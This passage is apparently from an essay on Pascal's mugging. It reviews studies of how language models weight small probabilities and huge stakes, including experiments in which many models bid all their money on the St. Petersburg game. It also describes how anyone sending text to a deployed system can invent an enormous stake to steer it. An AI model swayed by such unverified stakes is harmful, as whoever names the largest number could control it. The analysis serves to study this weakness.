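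People offer only modest sums for the St. Petersburg gamble, which is some evidence that their overweighting doesn't keep growing as the formula implies. This evidence isn't conclusive, because doubt that anyone could pay the largest prizes may also keep their offers low.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight. If they are right, the response to a one-in-a-trillion chance may depend on whether the listener takes the possibility seriously. A mugger would then be more persuasive if he made the story vivid than if he claimed larger stakes.

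### Do language models weight rare outcomes this way?

Early evidence comes from *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (2024), in which Jia, Yuan and colleagues put three series of lottery choices to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, 300 times each, and fitted Prelec's probability weighting function to the results. All three models tended to overweight small probabilities, though to different degrees.

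Later evidence is less clear-cut. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the same family of lotteries, asking for each of 35 choices 256 times. They first checked whether prospect theory described the choices at all. For two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, it did not, by the standards they had set for prediction error and improvement over random guessing.

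They used Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, so the condition above applies directly to their estimates. (They write $\sigma$ for the exponent on money.)

| Model | Exponent for money | γ | Fit met their standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.585 | 0.753 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.534 | 0.577 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 3.645 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.503 | 0.896 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 0.867 | Yes |
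| GPT-5 Mini | 0.447 | 2.888 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 0.814 | Yes |

Five of the seven values of $\gamma$ are below 1, which means overweighting small probabilities. But $\gamma$ is larger than the exponent for money in every row, so none of these models should fall for a mugging. Taken literally, the estimates make a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000 worth about 0.33 to Mistral-7B and less than 0.02 to each of the others.

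I would not put much trust in that conclusion either. Wang and colleagues' formula for turning values into choices has no separate parameter for how consistently a model chooses, so a model that chooses somewhat at random will tend to get a low exponent for money, because a low exponent gives the options nearly equal values. This pushes the estimates towards the safe side of the condition. The fits by Ge and colleagues do include such a parameter, and when the odds are stated they put $\gamma$ below the exponent for money in five of seven commercial models, but three pairs of gambles are too few to settle the matter.

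Prelec's function has the opposite bias, since any overweighting implies unlimited growth. So Jia and colleagues' estimates imply that a large enough stake would sway their models, while Wang and colleagues' estimates imply that it wouldn't. Both teams took their lotteries from a study Tanaka and colleagues ran in Vietnam, in which the rarest prize had a probability of 10%. The contradiction comes largely from the formulas, because neither team has data for probabilities below 10%.

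How a system was trained may matter more than any fitted curve. For example, an agent trained on rewards limited to between −1 and 1 might resist promises of large gains for the same reason it neglects large disasters.

### Twenty-eight models and an infinite gamble

No published experiment appears to have tested a language model with a true Pascalian offer, which promises an astronomical payoff without credible odds. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. They asked 28 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg gamble. The models had to answer with a single number, and most had their reasoning mode switched off.

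Most bids were low. With answer randomness set to zero, 25 models named a finite sum, with a median of $20. With more randomness, 26 did, with a median of $10. An expected-value maximizer with unlimited money would pay any price, so at first sight vast, unlikely prizes influence the models about as little as they influence people.

Other versions of the game make this look less like good judgement. In one, the game stopped after 20 flips, which lowers the expected value from infinity to $21. Huang and colleagues classed 25 or 26 of the models, depending on the setting, as following the expected value. Many models were therefore willing to pay more for the shortened game, although it never pays more than the original and occasionally pays much less. They may have learned that the usual answer to a famous puzzle is a small number, and calculated the expected value when the puzzle looked unfamiliar.

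The results were more worrying when the prompt said the models had $100 or $10,000. Of the 28 models, 13 then fell into a category for those that bid roughly everything they had or named an infinite sum. A player who pays $10,000 has only a 1 in 8,192 chance of getting the money back.

Asking for the expected value first raised the number of models in that category from 13 to 18 or 19, depending on the randomness setting. This is the weakness that worried Yudkowsky. The agent follows a calculation too faithfully, and it can do so without any overweighting. Asking the models to imagine being human moved some of them away from the mathematical extremes, but about two-thirds of the classifications stayed the same across all the altered versions of the game.

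The game still differs from a mugging in important ways. Its odds are exact, nobody has a motive to lie about them, and the player always wins at least $2. A more direct test would vary the promised payoff over many orders of magnitude and check whether larger promises made a model more likely to comply. Experimenters should also ask only some of the models for a probability first. In the contract decisions studied by Barkan and colleagues, models largely followed the chances of success they had just written down, so writing down a small probability first may make a model more likely to comply with a mugger.

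### Stakes described in a story

Real claims about stakes come with a story, which can change a model's choices even when the numbers stay the same. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models a series of invented dilemmas. In some, the models chose among three options with an expected value of 0.5: a sure gain of 0.5, a 50% chance of gaining 1, or a 25% chance of gaining 2. In others, they chose among equivalent ways of preventing a loss.

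In a story about a championship game, the models chose the 25% option 86% of the time when their team was losing, but only about 1% of the time when the game was tied. In a story about changing careers, they instead chose safer options when they faced a loss. In three stories about international crises, they picked the riskiest option only once in more than 700 decisions. When Payne replaced the stories with symbols, the two models he tested were indifferent between the options every time.

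The symbolic problem is a weaker comparison than it looks. The models answered as if value were strictly proportional to points, apparently because the problem defined it that way, and under that definition indifference is the only correct answer. But in the championship story, a team 15 points behind with two minutes left has good reason to gamble.

The equal expected values also limit what the experiment can tell us about vast stakes. When calculation gives no reason to prefer any option, the framing can determine the choice. OpenAI's o3 calculated the expected values in about 85% of the military decisions and still responded to the framing, but doing so didn't lower its expected value. The experiment didn't test whether framing could persuade a model to accept a much worse option.

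The crisis stories suggest that grave language can make models more cautious rather than more willing to gamble. But this caution may not protect them. Five dollars is a small price for preventing a catastrophe, so a mugger can present paying as the cautious choice.

Since Payne's lowest probability was 25%, his results say nothing about how models treat rare outcomes.

### Odds expressed in words

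People who make claims about vast stakes rarely give a numerical probability. They are more likely to say that a disaster is possible, or unlikely but not out of the question. Wang and colleagues studied 14 such expressions by offering models two chances of winning the same prize, one given as a number and the other in words. They took the number at which a model chose both options equally often as the probability that the model assigned to the expression.

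The models agreed fairly well on the order of the expressions but less well on the numbers. Wang and colleagues then replaced each probability in the original lotteries with the expression that each model had treated as closest to it. The exponent for money changed little in most models, but the weighting of probabilities and the sensitivity to losses changed more. In most models $\gamma$ went up, which by the formula means that they overweighted small chances less, or even underweighted them.

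Some of this may come from the method. A model's readings of two probability expressions rarely add up to 100%, so Wang and colleagues rescaled each pair. Readings of 30% and 90%, for example, would become 25% and 75%. The lotteries described in words may therefore have differed slightly from those described in numbers.

For claims about vast stakes, the phrases for the lowest probabilities matter most. In the human ratings that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, "very unlikely" and "highly unlikely" both correspond to about 10%. Suppose a speaker admits that a threat to a billion people is highly unlikely to be real. A listener who takes the phrase to mean 10% will infer an expected loss of 100 million lives. The speaker may have meant one in a billion, which would make the expected loss one life.

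This would exaggerate the stake even if the listener weighted probabilities without distortion. The exaggeration may also be avoidable, since people interpret such phrases differently depending on context. They might well read "highly unlikely" as a much smaller number when the subject is the end of the world, but we can't tell from the ratings.

### Whether to believe the speaker

The mugger's promise differs from a described gamble because he states a prize, but the listener can't take his word for its probability. The listener has to estimate it, and an extravagant promise is a reason to suspect a lie. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that if the claim of magic powers is false, the speaker has opened with an outrageous lie told for profit. Another replied that this doesn't help someone who strictly calculates expected value, because being almost certain of a lie still leaves a small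 probability that the promise is true, and the stake can be large enough to outweigh how unlikely it is.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested how quickly belief in a promise should fall as the promise grows. If the fate of a vast number of people depends on one person's choice, very few people can be in that position, so the probability that you are one of them should fall in proportion to the number at stake. The Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging* traces this "leverage penalty" to a comment Hanson made on Yudkowsky's post. It also gives Yudkowsky's objection that the penalty could lead someone to dismiss such a claim even when there is enough evidence to take it seriously.

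Hanson's penalty keeps the expected stake constant, so an expected-value maximizer has no reason to prefer larger promises. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, however, larger promises are still worth more after the same penalty. To prevent this for a listener with $\gamma = 0.61$ and $\alpha = 0.88$, belief must fall faster than $X^{-0.88/0.61}$, or $X^{-1.44}$, as the promise $X$ grows. Each time the promise becomes ten times larger, this listener must find it at least 28 times less credible, while an expected-value maximizer need only find it ten times less credible.

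Real listeners probably don't adjust their beliefs so finely. They may treat every promise beyond a certain size as simply enormous, so adding zeros would change neither its appeal nor its credibility. A listener who has ignored many extravagant promises and never regretted it may also treat the chance that the mugger's promise is true as zero, much as safe experience weakened the effect of warnings in Barron and colleagues' experiments.

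Suspicion of claims about vast stakes is useful in a deployed system because anyone who can send it text can invent a stake. If the system gives more weight to larger numbers without checking them, whoever names the largest number can control it. Ignoring every stake it can't verify would prevent this, but the system would then also ignore true warnings about disasters that have not happened yet.

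Distrusting people who make claims about vast stakes does not help when they are honest. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint without claiming any magic powers. The stranger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on realistic, though tiny, chances that an everyday action will affect it. The person being asked can believe all of this and still have to decide how much weight to give a tiny chance of a vast effect.
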